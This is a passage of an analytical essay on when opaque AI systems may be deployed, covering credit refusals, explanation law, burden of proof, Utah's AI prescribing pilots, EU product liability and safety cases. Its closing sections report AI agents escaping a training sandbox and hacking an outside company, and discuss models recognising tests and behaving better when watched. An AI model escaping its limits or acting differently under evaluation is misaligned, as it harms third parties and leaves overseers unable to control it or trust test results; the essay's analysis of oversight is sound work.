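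This reply gives the bank a good reason to use machine learning, but a weaker reason to use an opaque model. If people have approved a short list of inputs, an interpretable model can often learn how to weigh them, including the combined effect of low income and high debts. That makes premise (3), that no available alternative is better, harder to defend.

Robbins also seems to assume that anyone who can check an explanation could have listed the acceptable considerations beforehand. But people can often judge a consideration they had not thought of. A loan officer who had never wondered about applicants' height would still recognise it as a bad reason to refuse someone. Robbins discusses a medical system that treats an unfamiliar feature, a particular eye colour, as a sign of disease. Doctors could test whether the eye colour indicates the disease and, if it does, write it into an ordinary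 program. They could not do the same for the thousands of small features that make a mole look malignant.

### Reasons that move a decision and reasons that justify it

Babic and colleagues question whether Steve needs to know what led to the model's output. They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which really count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood so that the blood service will test him for a disease he may have caught. We understand why he did it, but he had no good justification, because he put other people at risk when he could have asked his doctor for a test. They argue that methods such as LIME are meant to provide something like a motivating reason but don't, and that people like Steve need a normative one.

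Babic and colleagues compare this with appeals in American federal courts. An appeal judge looks only at whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors. The appeal judge doesn't try to find out what went on in the trial judge's mind, even if the trial judge is a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues allow an exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. This exception is important because evidence of a bribe is evidence about what influenced the decision.

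In the main example, Tom is waiting for a kidney transplant and wants to know why an automated system ranked him so low. A list of the inputs that lowered his rank wouldn't tell him whether it is justified. To justify it, the hospital would have to compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of healthy life with those of other patients. The hospital might also hold that some considerations, such as race, must never count, whatever the consequences.

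Babic and colleagues then imagine a queue of 100 patients. The first 50 places go to White patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the rest go to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health, including Tom in place 57. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, though they consider the defence that the hospital drew lots. That defence is not credible, because a fair draw would put all the White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws.

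The hospital could give a better defence by saying that it treats the sickest patients first, which Babic and colleagues elsewhere consider a plausible starting point for a flu outbreak. That rule would produce exactly this queue, but so would a rule that put White patients first. The hospital could give Tom this justification whichever rule the system followed, and nobody could tell from the queue whether it was true. To find out, the hospital could add two invented patients of the same age, a White one in good health and a Black one in poor health, and see which the system put first.

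Some philosophers go further and argue that a system which can be justified doesn't need to be transparent. They would even let a second AI system write the justification, because an argument for a wrong decision will usually contain a mistake that a competent person can spot. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating this because they think people have to do the moral reasoning. The justifications might also be inconsistent. The bank might tell Steve that it refuses applicants whose debts exceed 35% of their income, and tell somebody else that the limit is 45%. Either limit would be reasonable, so a person who read only one letter would find nothing wrong with it, and somebody has to compare the letters to catch the inconsistency.

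Babic and colleagues don't think every decision needs a justification. Nobody needs one for each trade that an automated system makes on a stock exchange, but a patient who is refused scarce medical care may have a right to one. For decisions in between, organisations could provide one on request. Having to state a justification exposes the decision to scrutiny, and it can show respect for the person refused even if nothing changes. They also recognise a worse motive for giving justifications, which is to placate people so that they stop complaining. Steve's bank could justify its refusal without knowing anything about the model's internals, by saying that it doesn't lend at a risk of 20% or more and that a well-tested model puts his risk at 30%.

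### A correct refusal for a discriminatory reason

Suppose Steve is Black and lives in a mostly Black district, and his debts do make him likely to default. The bank reruns his application with an address in a mostly White district and changes nothing else. His predicted risk falls from 30% to 15%, so he would have got the loan with that address. He later borrows the money elsewhere and fails to repay it. The refusal was correct in that the bank avoided a bad loan.

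Robbins's position implies that the bank still wronged Steve. He discusses an algorithm that labels someone a dangerous criminal because of their race, and argues that their race doesn't justify the label even if they are in fact dangerous. A defender of justifiability could reply that Steve's debts were a good reason to refuse him, so it doesn't matter whether the model responded to his address. But the bank would have accepted someone with the same debts and a different address. Since it doesn't treat those debts as a good enough reason to refuse other people, it can't use them to justify refusing Steve.

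So what caused the decision does matter, just as it would if a judge had taken a bribe. But Steve most needs to know whether the bank would have lent to him at another address, and the bank found that out by testing the system from outside. The objection therefore weakens premise (4) less than it first appears to. The bank owes Steve an assurance that it didn't refuse him because of his race, and testing can often support that assurance.

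Testing can't always rule out discrimination. Even if the bank removes the address, the model might recover much of the same information from a combination of first name, employer and shopping habits. The bank could look for this by comparing the scores of Black and White applicants with similar finances, but only if it knows their race. If the bank can't rule out discrimination by testing, it can't give Steve the assurance it owes him, and it should switch to a model that people can read or stop using the score to refuse people. It would still need to compare scores with a readable model, but it could at least see which inputs to worry about.

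The case is harder if Steve's address improves the forecast. Past discrimination has left some districts poorer than others, so two people with the same income and debts may differ in how much their families could help them in a crisis. Some philosophers think that a bank can use such information and still follow a fair procedure, even if the overall result is unjust, because it judges everybody by how likely they are to repay. Others would object that Steve shouldn't get a lower score because his neighbours are poor. Making the model transparent wouldn't resolve this disagreement, since a scorecard that openly deducted points for his address would raise the same question.

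### Contesting the refusal

Some objections to a refusal are easy to handle. If the bank has counted another person's debts as Steve's, he only needs to see his data. If it doesn't know about his new job, he can tell it. Buijsman thinks objections to the reasoning are harder to handle, because someone can accept every fact in the file and still reject the conclusion. He sees no good alternative to an explanation in these cases, since nobody can argue against reasoning they haven't seen.

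Suppose half of Steve's debt is a loan for a training course he just finished, and he thinks the bank should not treat it like credit card debt. If the application form has a single box for all debts, the form alone shows that the model can't have told them apart. If the form has separate boxes, the bank can move the loan amount from one box to the other and see whether the score changes. Either way, Steve can find out enough to make his objection.

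The bank then has to decide whether Steve is right. Buijsman mentions a framework in which people propose an alternative decision rule, and somebody tests whether it would do better than the existing one. He doubts that this would work well for opaque systems, because nobody knows the exact boundary between the cases they accept and reject. But the bank doesn't need to know the whole boundary to assess Steve's complaint. It can look up earlier borrowers who had just finished similar courses, and compare how many repaid with how many the model predicted would. If they repaid much more often than predicted, the bank should lend to Steve and correct the model. If there are too few of them to tell, say six, a loan officer will have to use judgement.

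Steve therefore needs someone at the bank with the authority to overrule the model and the time to look into his complaint. Without that person, an explanation would only help him understand a mistake he can't get fixed.

### Who answers for a mistake

If the bank discriminated against Steve, someone should be answerable for it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. People who can expect blame have an incentive to be careful. And someone who suffers discrimination, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, seems entitled to have a person admit the wrong, apologise and make amends. They worry that AI creates *responsibility gaps*, in which people are wronged and nobody is to blame.

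In an example from Baum and colleagues, a manager called Herbert rejects a Black job applicant, April, because a hiring system advised him to. The system is biased, but an independent body has accredited it, and Herbert reasonably believes that it is sound. He knows that he is rejecting April but isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't responsible for the discrimination. They compare him to someone who switches on a light and electrocutes a neighbour through a fault that nobody could have foreseen. The developers may not be to blame either if they tested the system carefully. So having a human make the final decision isn't enough to ensure that someone is responsible for the discrimination.

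An explanation would give Herbert a chance to notice the problem. If he learned that April's university and postcode had counted against her, he might recognise that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood is mostly Black.

Baum and colleagues think that Herbert is in an even worse position when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he had put April among his top three candidates and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have picked up a pattern he missed, such as people with her qualifications soon leaving for better jobs. Baum and colleagues argue that whatever he decides will be arbitrary, because he can't tell which is true. They conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless if Herbert agrees with it and undermines his responsibility if he doesn't.

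People can learn more from a track record than the dilemma implies. If a loan officer is right about 75% of applicants, the model is right about 85%, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 67.5% of applicants. When they agree, they will be right roughly 94% of the time, which makes agreement very useful. When they disagree, the model will be right roughly 65% of the time, so an officer who follows it isn't choosing arbitrarily. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record reduces the problem, but note that it can be hard to establish in tasks such as hiring. Many lenders don't have one, but Steve's bank does because it lent to a random sample of applicants.

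Even a good track record doesn't let the officer say whether this refusal was discriminatory. Baum and colleagues are right about that, but other people at the bank can answer for more than Baum and colleagues suggest. Its managers chose the model, set the 20% limit and decided which tests to run. If they never checked whether the address affected the score, they are to blame for what happened to Steve, since a simple test would have revealed the effect. If they ran every reasonable test and missed some obscure combination of inputs, perhaps nobody is to blame. The bank should still apologise, reconsider his application and compensate him for the delay. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation may sometimes justify an arrangement in which nobody can be held responsible.

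### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit check suggested that the customer couldn't afford it.

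The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's.

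This is very close to what Steve's bank learned by rerunning his application. The ruling supports premise (4) to that extent, since the Court did not consider a complete account of the computation a good explanation. But the principles have to be those *actually applied*, so a bank can't satisfy the ruling with a plausible justification unrelated to how it reached the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems for assessing creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*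 (July 2026). The new date for uses such as credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then.

American credit applicants have had a right to reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, doesn't let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, even if the lender doesn't understand its own model.

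American rules don't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and the official commentary discourages them from listing more than four reasons. Steve's letter could give just "income" and "level of debt". Both would be accurate, but he might respond by looking for a better-paid job, which wouldn't get him the loan.

The commentary also suggests choosing as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. This suits a scorecard, where each factor has its own points. An opaque model has no such points, so the bank would first have to divide the score among the factors with a method such as SHAP, and another method might rank them differently. If the bank also told Steve that he would have got the loan with average debts, he could act on that, and the bank could check the claim by running the model once more.

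## Who must prove that an opaque system is acceptable

Steve's bank could answer many of his questions because it had once lent to a random sample of applicants. Most deployers have worse evidence but still have to decide what to do. Premise (5) requires the deployer to have shown, to a standard appropriate to the stakes, that the other premises are true. This places the *burden of proof* on the deployer, who must supply the evidence and loses if it falls short.

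People who argue about the burden of proof often fail to separate who must supply the evidence, how strong it must be, and what should happen until it arrives. A critic might agree with a clinic that the clinic must test its mole classifier, and that 300 moles would be enough, but still object if the clinic uses the classifier on patients before the test is complete.

### Two defaults

When London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", he was also assigning a burden of proof. He objects to the preference unless there is "concrete assurance" that patients will gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy. Suppose an opaque classifier finds 90 of every 100 melanomas and a readable one finds 85. On London's view, anyone who prefers the readable one must name a benefit that makes up for five more missed melanomas in every 100. Figures showing that the clinic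 would discover faults sooner might be enough, but saying that people can understand the model would not be.

Robbins starts from the opposite default, that nobody should use a classifier of unknown accuracy except in a test. Under that default, the clinic can't defend using the classifier by saying that nobody has shown it to be bad.

These defaults conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different situations. London is discussing a choice between models of known accuracy, while Robbins is discussing a system whose accuracy is unknown. Before a system is used, London wants developers to test it on several datasets from different settings, look for the conditions under which it fails, and compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. London also wants hospitals to keep auditing it afterwards. Neither London nor Robbins would let a hospital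 use an untested sepsis alarm, though London's requirements are more demanding than anything Robbins says about testing.

London and Robbins disagree about systems that are hard to test, such as Robbins's triage robot. Robbins would keep it out of hospitals, while London's argument suggests attempting a trial and using the robot if it does better than the staff.

For an untested system, Robbins's default seems right, mainly because the deployer can get the evidence much more easily than anyone else. A clinic can compare a classifier's labels with biopsy results for 300 moles, while a patient has only one mole to check. The clinic also chose to use the classifier and benefits from it.

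### The cost of waiting

Waiting for proof can do harm too. The Swedish mammography trial took nearly five years to produce its final results. If screening with AI finds more of the dangerous cancers, some women elsewhere missed that benefit during those years because their hospitals were waiting for the results.

*Stop comparing spells* objects that arguments from urgency rest on a false choice between interpretable and effective models. Many medical problems have interpretable solutions, but these take longer to develop because researchers have to study the physiology more deeply. Researchers under time and funding pressure choose black boxes, which are faster to train and easier to validate. Medicine may then depend on methods that nobody knows how to repair.

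This is a good argument for funding work on interpretable models. It is much less useful to a hospital that has to choose this year, because the hospital can't use a model that nobody has built. A health ministry planning for the next decade should take it more seriously, because if every hospital settles for the black box, nobody will have much reason to fund interpretable models.

### How sure the deployer has to be

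A simple rule shows how the required evidence depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a system is sound, meaning that it works as well as its developer says. If it is sound, using it gains *B* compared with not using it. If it isn't, using it loses *L*. The expected gain is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If an unsound system would do nine times as much harm as a sound one would do good (*L* = 9*B*), the deployer should use the system only if the probability that it is sound exceeds 90%. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the probability must exceed 99%.

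This probability is different from the system's accuracy. A clinic could be 99% sure that a classifier gets 85% of moles right, and that accuracy might be good enough if dermatologists get 75% right. Or the clinic could have little reason to believe a brochure's claim of 98% accuracy.

Suppose a sound system is wrong in 1% of cases and an unsound one in 5%. Each correct answer in a test then multiplies the odds that the system is sound by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. The table shows how many correct answers in a row would satisfy the rule.

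| Probability of soundness before the test | To exceed 90% | To exceed 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 | 112 |
| 10% | 107 | 165 |

Someone who starts out only 10% confident that a system is acceptable needs just 53 more correct answers from it than someone who starts at 50%. Each mistake the system makes adds about 39 to the number required. So if a clinic can get biopsy results for a few hundred moles, the starting point hardly matters. It matters much more for driverless cars, because learning much about death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and people have to act on their initial assumptions for years.

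The calculation overstates how much testing can show, because real systems aren't limited to two possible error rates and the test cases may not resemble future ones.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares using a system with not using it, but the deployer can often test it further. Suppose that *B* and *L* are yearly amounts, *L* is 9*B*, the system would be in use for ten years, and one year of testing or use is enough to find out whether it is sound.

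| Policy | If *p* is 80% | If *p* is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 | 0 |
| Use it for ten years regardless | −10*B* | +5*B* |
| Test it for a year without acting on its outputs, then use it only if sound | +7.2*B* | +8.55*B* |
| Use it at once, and stop after a year if unsound | +6.2*B* | +9.05*B* |

At 80%, the deployer is right to follow the rule and not use the system yet, but should still test it, because testing is worth much more than giving up. At 95%, which is above the threshold, the best policy is to use the system at once if somebody would notice within a year that it was unsound, and to test it first otherwise. Missed melanomas can take years to come to light, so a clinic has more reason to test first than a shop that uses AI to predict bread sales.

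Irreversible harm also favours testing first. In the last row of the table, a deployer who discovers that the system is unsound can limit the loss by stopping. If the first year's harm couldn't be undone and came to 90*B* instead of 9*B*, then at a 95% probability that the system is sound, using it at once would be worth only 5*B*, while testing it first would still be worth 8.55*B*.

The rule also adds gains and losses together no matter who gets them. A bank that saves money with an opaque model may gain more than its applicants lose, but the applicants could still fairly complain that they never agreed to bear the risk. Robbins similarly thinks no utilitarian calculation can remove the disturbing thought that a driverless car may hit a pedestrian for reasons nobody knows. But pedestrians benefit if driverless cars hit fewer of them than human drivers do, so the comparison with human drivers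 is relevant to them too, while the bank's applicants may get nothing in return for the risk.

The problem is smallest when the person who bears the risk is also the one who could benefit. A patient who is likely to die under ordinary care has little to lose from an opaque system and a lot to gain. Some philosophers would let physicians rely on black boxes only for patients like this, or when the physician can confirm the output independently. That seems too strict for a system that has done well in a trial, but it is reasonable for one that hasn't had a trial yet.

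*When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?* proposes that hospitals assess a black box by its technical robustness, how feasible it is to introduce, and its likely harms and benefits, instead of by its interpretability. A system with minimal risk could go into standard use, one with moderate risk would count as an innovative treatment, and one with high risk would be experimental. The paper's example is a large language model that helps to obtain patients' consent to surgery. If a promising system lacks good evidence, a hospital could study it under the rules for research instead of having to choose between using and prohibiting it.

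### Approval before sale

American regulation of medical devices puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. For the riskiest devices, the manufacturer has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For most AI devices, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Neither standard requires the manufacturer to make a neural network's internals understandable, so American law already accepts opaque systems in medicine based on outside evidence.

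The easier route is a weaker test than it sounds, because the older device may have reached the market by being compared with a still older one. If each of five successive devices found two percentage points fewer cancers than the one before, each step might look acceptable, but the last device would be ten points worse than the original. London recommends a trial against standard care, which would reveal the whole loss.

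### Utah's staged pilots

Utah lets patients use a system while evidence is still being collected. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant regulator to temporarily relax a state rule for one company. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these agreements don't affect the FDA's authority over medical devices.

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. As HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) explains, patients scan their faces with an app and fill in their medical history, and the software chooses from eight topical medicines. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. For the first 100 patients, physicians review each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, they review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued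 them. From then on, they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

Nolla has to earn each reduction in oversight. Before the first stage can end, the AI's decisions must match the physicians' in at least 95% of cases, and it must never have missed a "hard stop", such as pregnancy or severe acne, that should send the patient to a human. If a serious adverse event occurs, the company has to report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

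This arrangement makes sense under the decision rule because review by physicians reduces *L*. Suppose unsound prescribing would do 99 times as much harm as sound prescribing does good, but the physicians catch nine out of ten harmful prescriptions. *L* then falls from 99*B* to 9.9*B*, and the required probability falls from 99% to about 91%. The state can start with modest evidence but needs better evidence by the time the physicians scale back their review.

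One hundred patients may be too few to provide that better evidence. If the AI agreed with the physicians on 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement would run from about 89% to 98%. Hard stops are rarer still. If only ten of the patients should trigger one and the AI catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such cases. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps if those cases resemble the patients who sign up.

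Some of the hard stops don't depend on the opaque part of the system. Utah wants fixed rules for them, and anyone can read a rule that blocks every patient who reports being pregnant. Testers can also try it on invented patients. Severity is harder to check because the AI has to judge it from photographs. If it scores a severe case as moderate, a rule about severe cases won't apply. Nolla could test that judgment separately on a few hundred pictures of severe acne, without waiting for such patients to turn up.

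Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of whether a prescription is right. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may approve it without much thought, as some of the recruiters did with résumés. The State of Utah has published a more informative comparison for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Its reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, and the risk was generally mild when they disagreed with it. Two competent physicians often disagree, so it is unreasonable to expect an AI to always agree with both.

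Utah asks for stronger evidence when mistakes would do more harm or be harder to undo. For Legion Health's renewals of psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% and later above 99%, compared with 95% for acne creams. Utah also tightened its terms for Doctronic. Originally the whole pilot could advance once the company had filled 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. This is a sensible response to the reference-class problem, because the old total could have included 240 renewals of common medicines and only ten of a riskier kind.

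### A dispute about the meantime

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They worried that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. Two state officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because the pilot was still in its first phase and a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

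The two sides could have had this dispute even if they had agreed on what Doctronic had to prove. For the first phase, the officials had the better argument. If the physicians really review each renewal, patients run little extra risk, and suspending the pilot would have stopped it from producing evidence that both sides needed. But that argument no longer holds once the company moves to the next phase, in which the AI sends out renewals before a physician looks at them. The officials then have to rely on the results of the first phase.

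The board, which licenses the state's physicians, also had a point about who judges those results. Its members complained that nobody had consulted them. The state has since involved the board more. It removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says that AI tools practising medicine on their own would have to meet the same very high standards as humans, and he still doubts that they "can meet that burden".

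If a patient is harmed, the burden of proof arises again in court. Utah requires a licensed physician's name on each prescription, and the companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. But Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, points out in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor would be, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

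### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software as well as physical goods. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), older products stay under the previous rules, so both sets of rules will be in force for years.

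An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This can be hard to prove. For example, if a classifier labels a patient's melanoma harmless, that one miss doesn't prove a defect, because even an excellent classifier misses some melanomas.

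The directive helps the patient in two main ways. First, if the patient has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. Second, if the patient still faces excessive difficulties despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, whichever the patient shows to be likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

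The preamble published by the Council of the European Union shows that lawmakers had opaque AI in mind. It gives machine learning as an example of a complex technology and mentions cases in which a claimant would have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The patient doesn't have to explain why the system is hard to understand. National courts often require a high degree of probability, and the preamble justifies the lower standard on the grounds that the manufacturer has more expertise and information. It also says the aim is to avoid reversing the burden of proof.

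So the classifier's opacity can lower the standard of proof, but a patient can't win without producing other evidence. The law firm Jones Day writes in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that the presumptions might significantly erode the claimant's burden in practice. How much they erode it will depend on what courts accept as "likely".

Suppose the patient has dark skin, and the manufacturer's records show that the classifier caught only 4 of 10 malignant moles on dark skin. If the manufacturer sold the classifier without a warning, a defect seems likely, and the patient can show this without knowing how the network works internally. The patient would be worse off if the manufacturer had never tested the classifier on dark skin, because a court can't order the manufacturer to disclose results that don't exist, and somebody would have to run the test for the patient. A manufacturer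 shouldn't benefit from its own failure to test, so courts would do well to treat a missing basic test as evidence of a defect.

Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the individual manufacturer knew. The defence shouldn't succeed for the classifier merely because nobody can follow its network, since testing it on more pictures would have revealed the fault. The defence has a better chance if the fault depended on an obscure combination of features that no reasonable test would have covered.

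The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so Steve couldn't use it to claim for a wrongly refused loan. A product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the directive doesn't enforce premise (3). Because compensation comes after the harm, the directive doesn't stop manufacturers from selling an opaque system, though the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to test it first.

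Britain may also start treating software and AI systems as products under its own strict liability rules. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed this in October 2026. The consultation runs until January 2027.

### Safety cases

Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long had to write *safety cases*, structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases too. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

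Like premise (5), a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to give reasons for thinking that the model is safe. It isn't enough that nobody has found a problem. Writing the argument down step by step also lets a critic attack a particular step. For instance, if a developer argued that a model is safe because it can't reach the internet, a critic could accept the reasoning but look for a way for the model to get online.

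A developer that writes the safety case and also decides whether it is good enough is judging its own evidence. By then it has spent a great deal on the model and may be racing a competitor. Oil companies don't have the final say on the safety of their own rigs. Utah's companies can't set their own benchmarks either, and the state checks their key figures. Outside evaluators could provide some of the same protection by examining an AI company's safety case, provided that they can publish their findings and that an unfavourable verdict delays the release.

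## General-purpose models, whose uses cannot be listed in advance

Nearly every system discussed so far has one job, such as labelling moles or driving passengers around a city. A *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, can do tasks that nobody listed when its developers built it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before release, a single model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems about black holes and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

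Robbins deliberately left general-purpose machines out of his theory. He accepted the objection that envelopes would rule out general AI, because "general is the opposite of precise". A general machine would do many different tasks, with varied outputs and unlimited inputs. The exclusion mattered little to him in 2019, when he thought general AI wasn't even on the horizon and compared discussing it to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat. He had in mind a machine that outperforms people at just about any task. Whether or not current models do that, they have the features that led him to exclude such a machine, so his theory implies that nobody should use them.

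A deployer can give a general-purpose model a narrow job, so that conclusion is too strong. Suppose a bank has a model label each customer letter "complaint" or "not a complaint", and ordinary software discards any other output. This envelope is about as tight as the mole classifier's. The bank still knows little about the training data, so it has to test the model on letters from its own customers. Premise (3), about alternatives, also applies to the job and not to the model. If the bank used the same model to decide on loans, it would have to compare the model with a loan scorecard, and the model's ability in physics would be irrelevant.

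*Agents* are harder to constrain. An agent is a model that pursues a goal by acting through other software, for example by running commands, browsing websites or sending messages. People use agents to avoid specifying each step, so nobody can list the outputs beforehand.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

One of Robbins's own examples suggests a different kind of limit. He says that a machine that can shoot bullets may be acceptable if it stands in a bulletproof room and fires only when a user tells it to. The room limits what the bullets can reach rather than what the machine does. Developers now constrain agents in a similar way, through permissions that limit which files, networks and tools they can use.

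OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains how a *sandbox* restricts what Codex, the company's coding agent, can access while it runs. Someone who wants to organise their photographs can let the agent read and change one folder, and block its access to the network. They don't need to predict what it will do there, because at worst it will ruin the photographs, which is tolerable if they have copies. So premise (1), which requires people to know and tolerate the worst result, can be true even of a system with unlimited outputs.

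Limiting an agent's permissions works best for tasks that need few of them. An agent that answers someone's email has to read private messages and send new ones, and those two permissions are enough for it to send a confidential message to the wrong person. Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. By default, Codex can read many files on a computer, possibly including some that contain access keys, but it can't use the network to upload them. A user who switches on the network to download software loses that protection. OpenAI says harmful actions remain possible even within the default limits, so it also relies on training the model to do what the user intends.

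The limits also have to work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its research systems and paused some training in August. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access because of a configuration mistake, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI discovered a missing limit because a model used it, whereas the Danish Business Authority had discovered one when an outside evaluator submitted a picture of a toy.

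OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the limits the company has since adopted. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict the models' privileges, virtual machines separate them from the underlying computers, and further barriers cut the cluster off from the internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents practise on stored copies of web pages instead, and can communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed.

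If a model gets out anyway, OpenAI can stop it within 35 seconds of a halt order. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model must get permission from a central service before the model can produce output. The service refuses permission after a halt order, and if the service fails, no model that depends on it can produce output. This is a good design because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

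Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the harm and on how quickly someone notices it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Stopping them then would have prevented the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a different one. The September incident is better evidence. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Either delay would be too long if the agent were making a payment or deleting someone's only copy of a file.

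OpenAI's tightest limits apply during training. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once employees use a model for their work, they can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on monitoring and on the model's *alignment*, meaning how closely it behaves as its developers intend. So people relax the limits as the model becomes useful, and they need tests to show that it will behave well without those limits.

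### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a drug or a mole classifier, a general-purpose model takes in a description of its whole situation and can sometimes tell that the situation is artificial. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, reports that in one of the institute's tests an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model expressed such suspicions more often than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real-world settings harder to predict. OpenAI also found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

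A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could weaken premise (2), about outside tests. Suppose an unsafe model would do something harmful in 5% of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, testers have about a 95% chance of catching it within 59 tasks. Now suppose it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of test tasks. It will then fail only 0.2% of test tasks, and testers will need about 1,500 tasks to have the same chance of catching it. If it suspects every test, they will never catch it this way.

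That is the worst case, and AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic asks Claude in its published principles to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this perfectly, test results would still be informative even if it recognised every test. Testers therefore need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, which is harder to measure than how often it mentions one.

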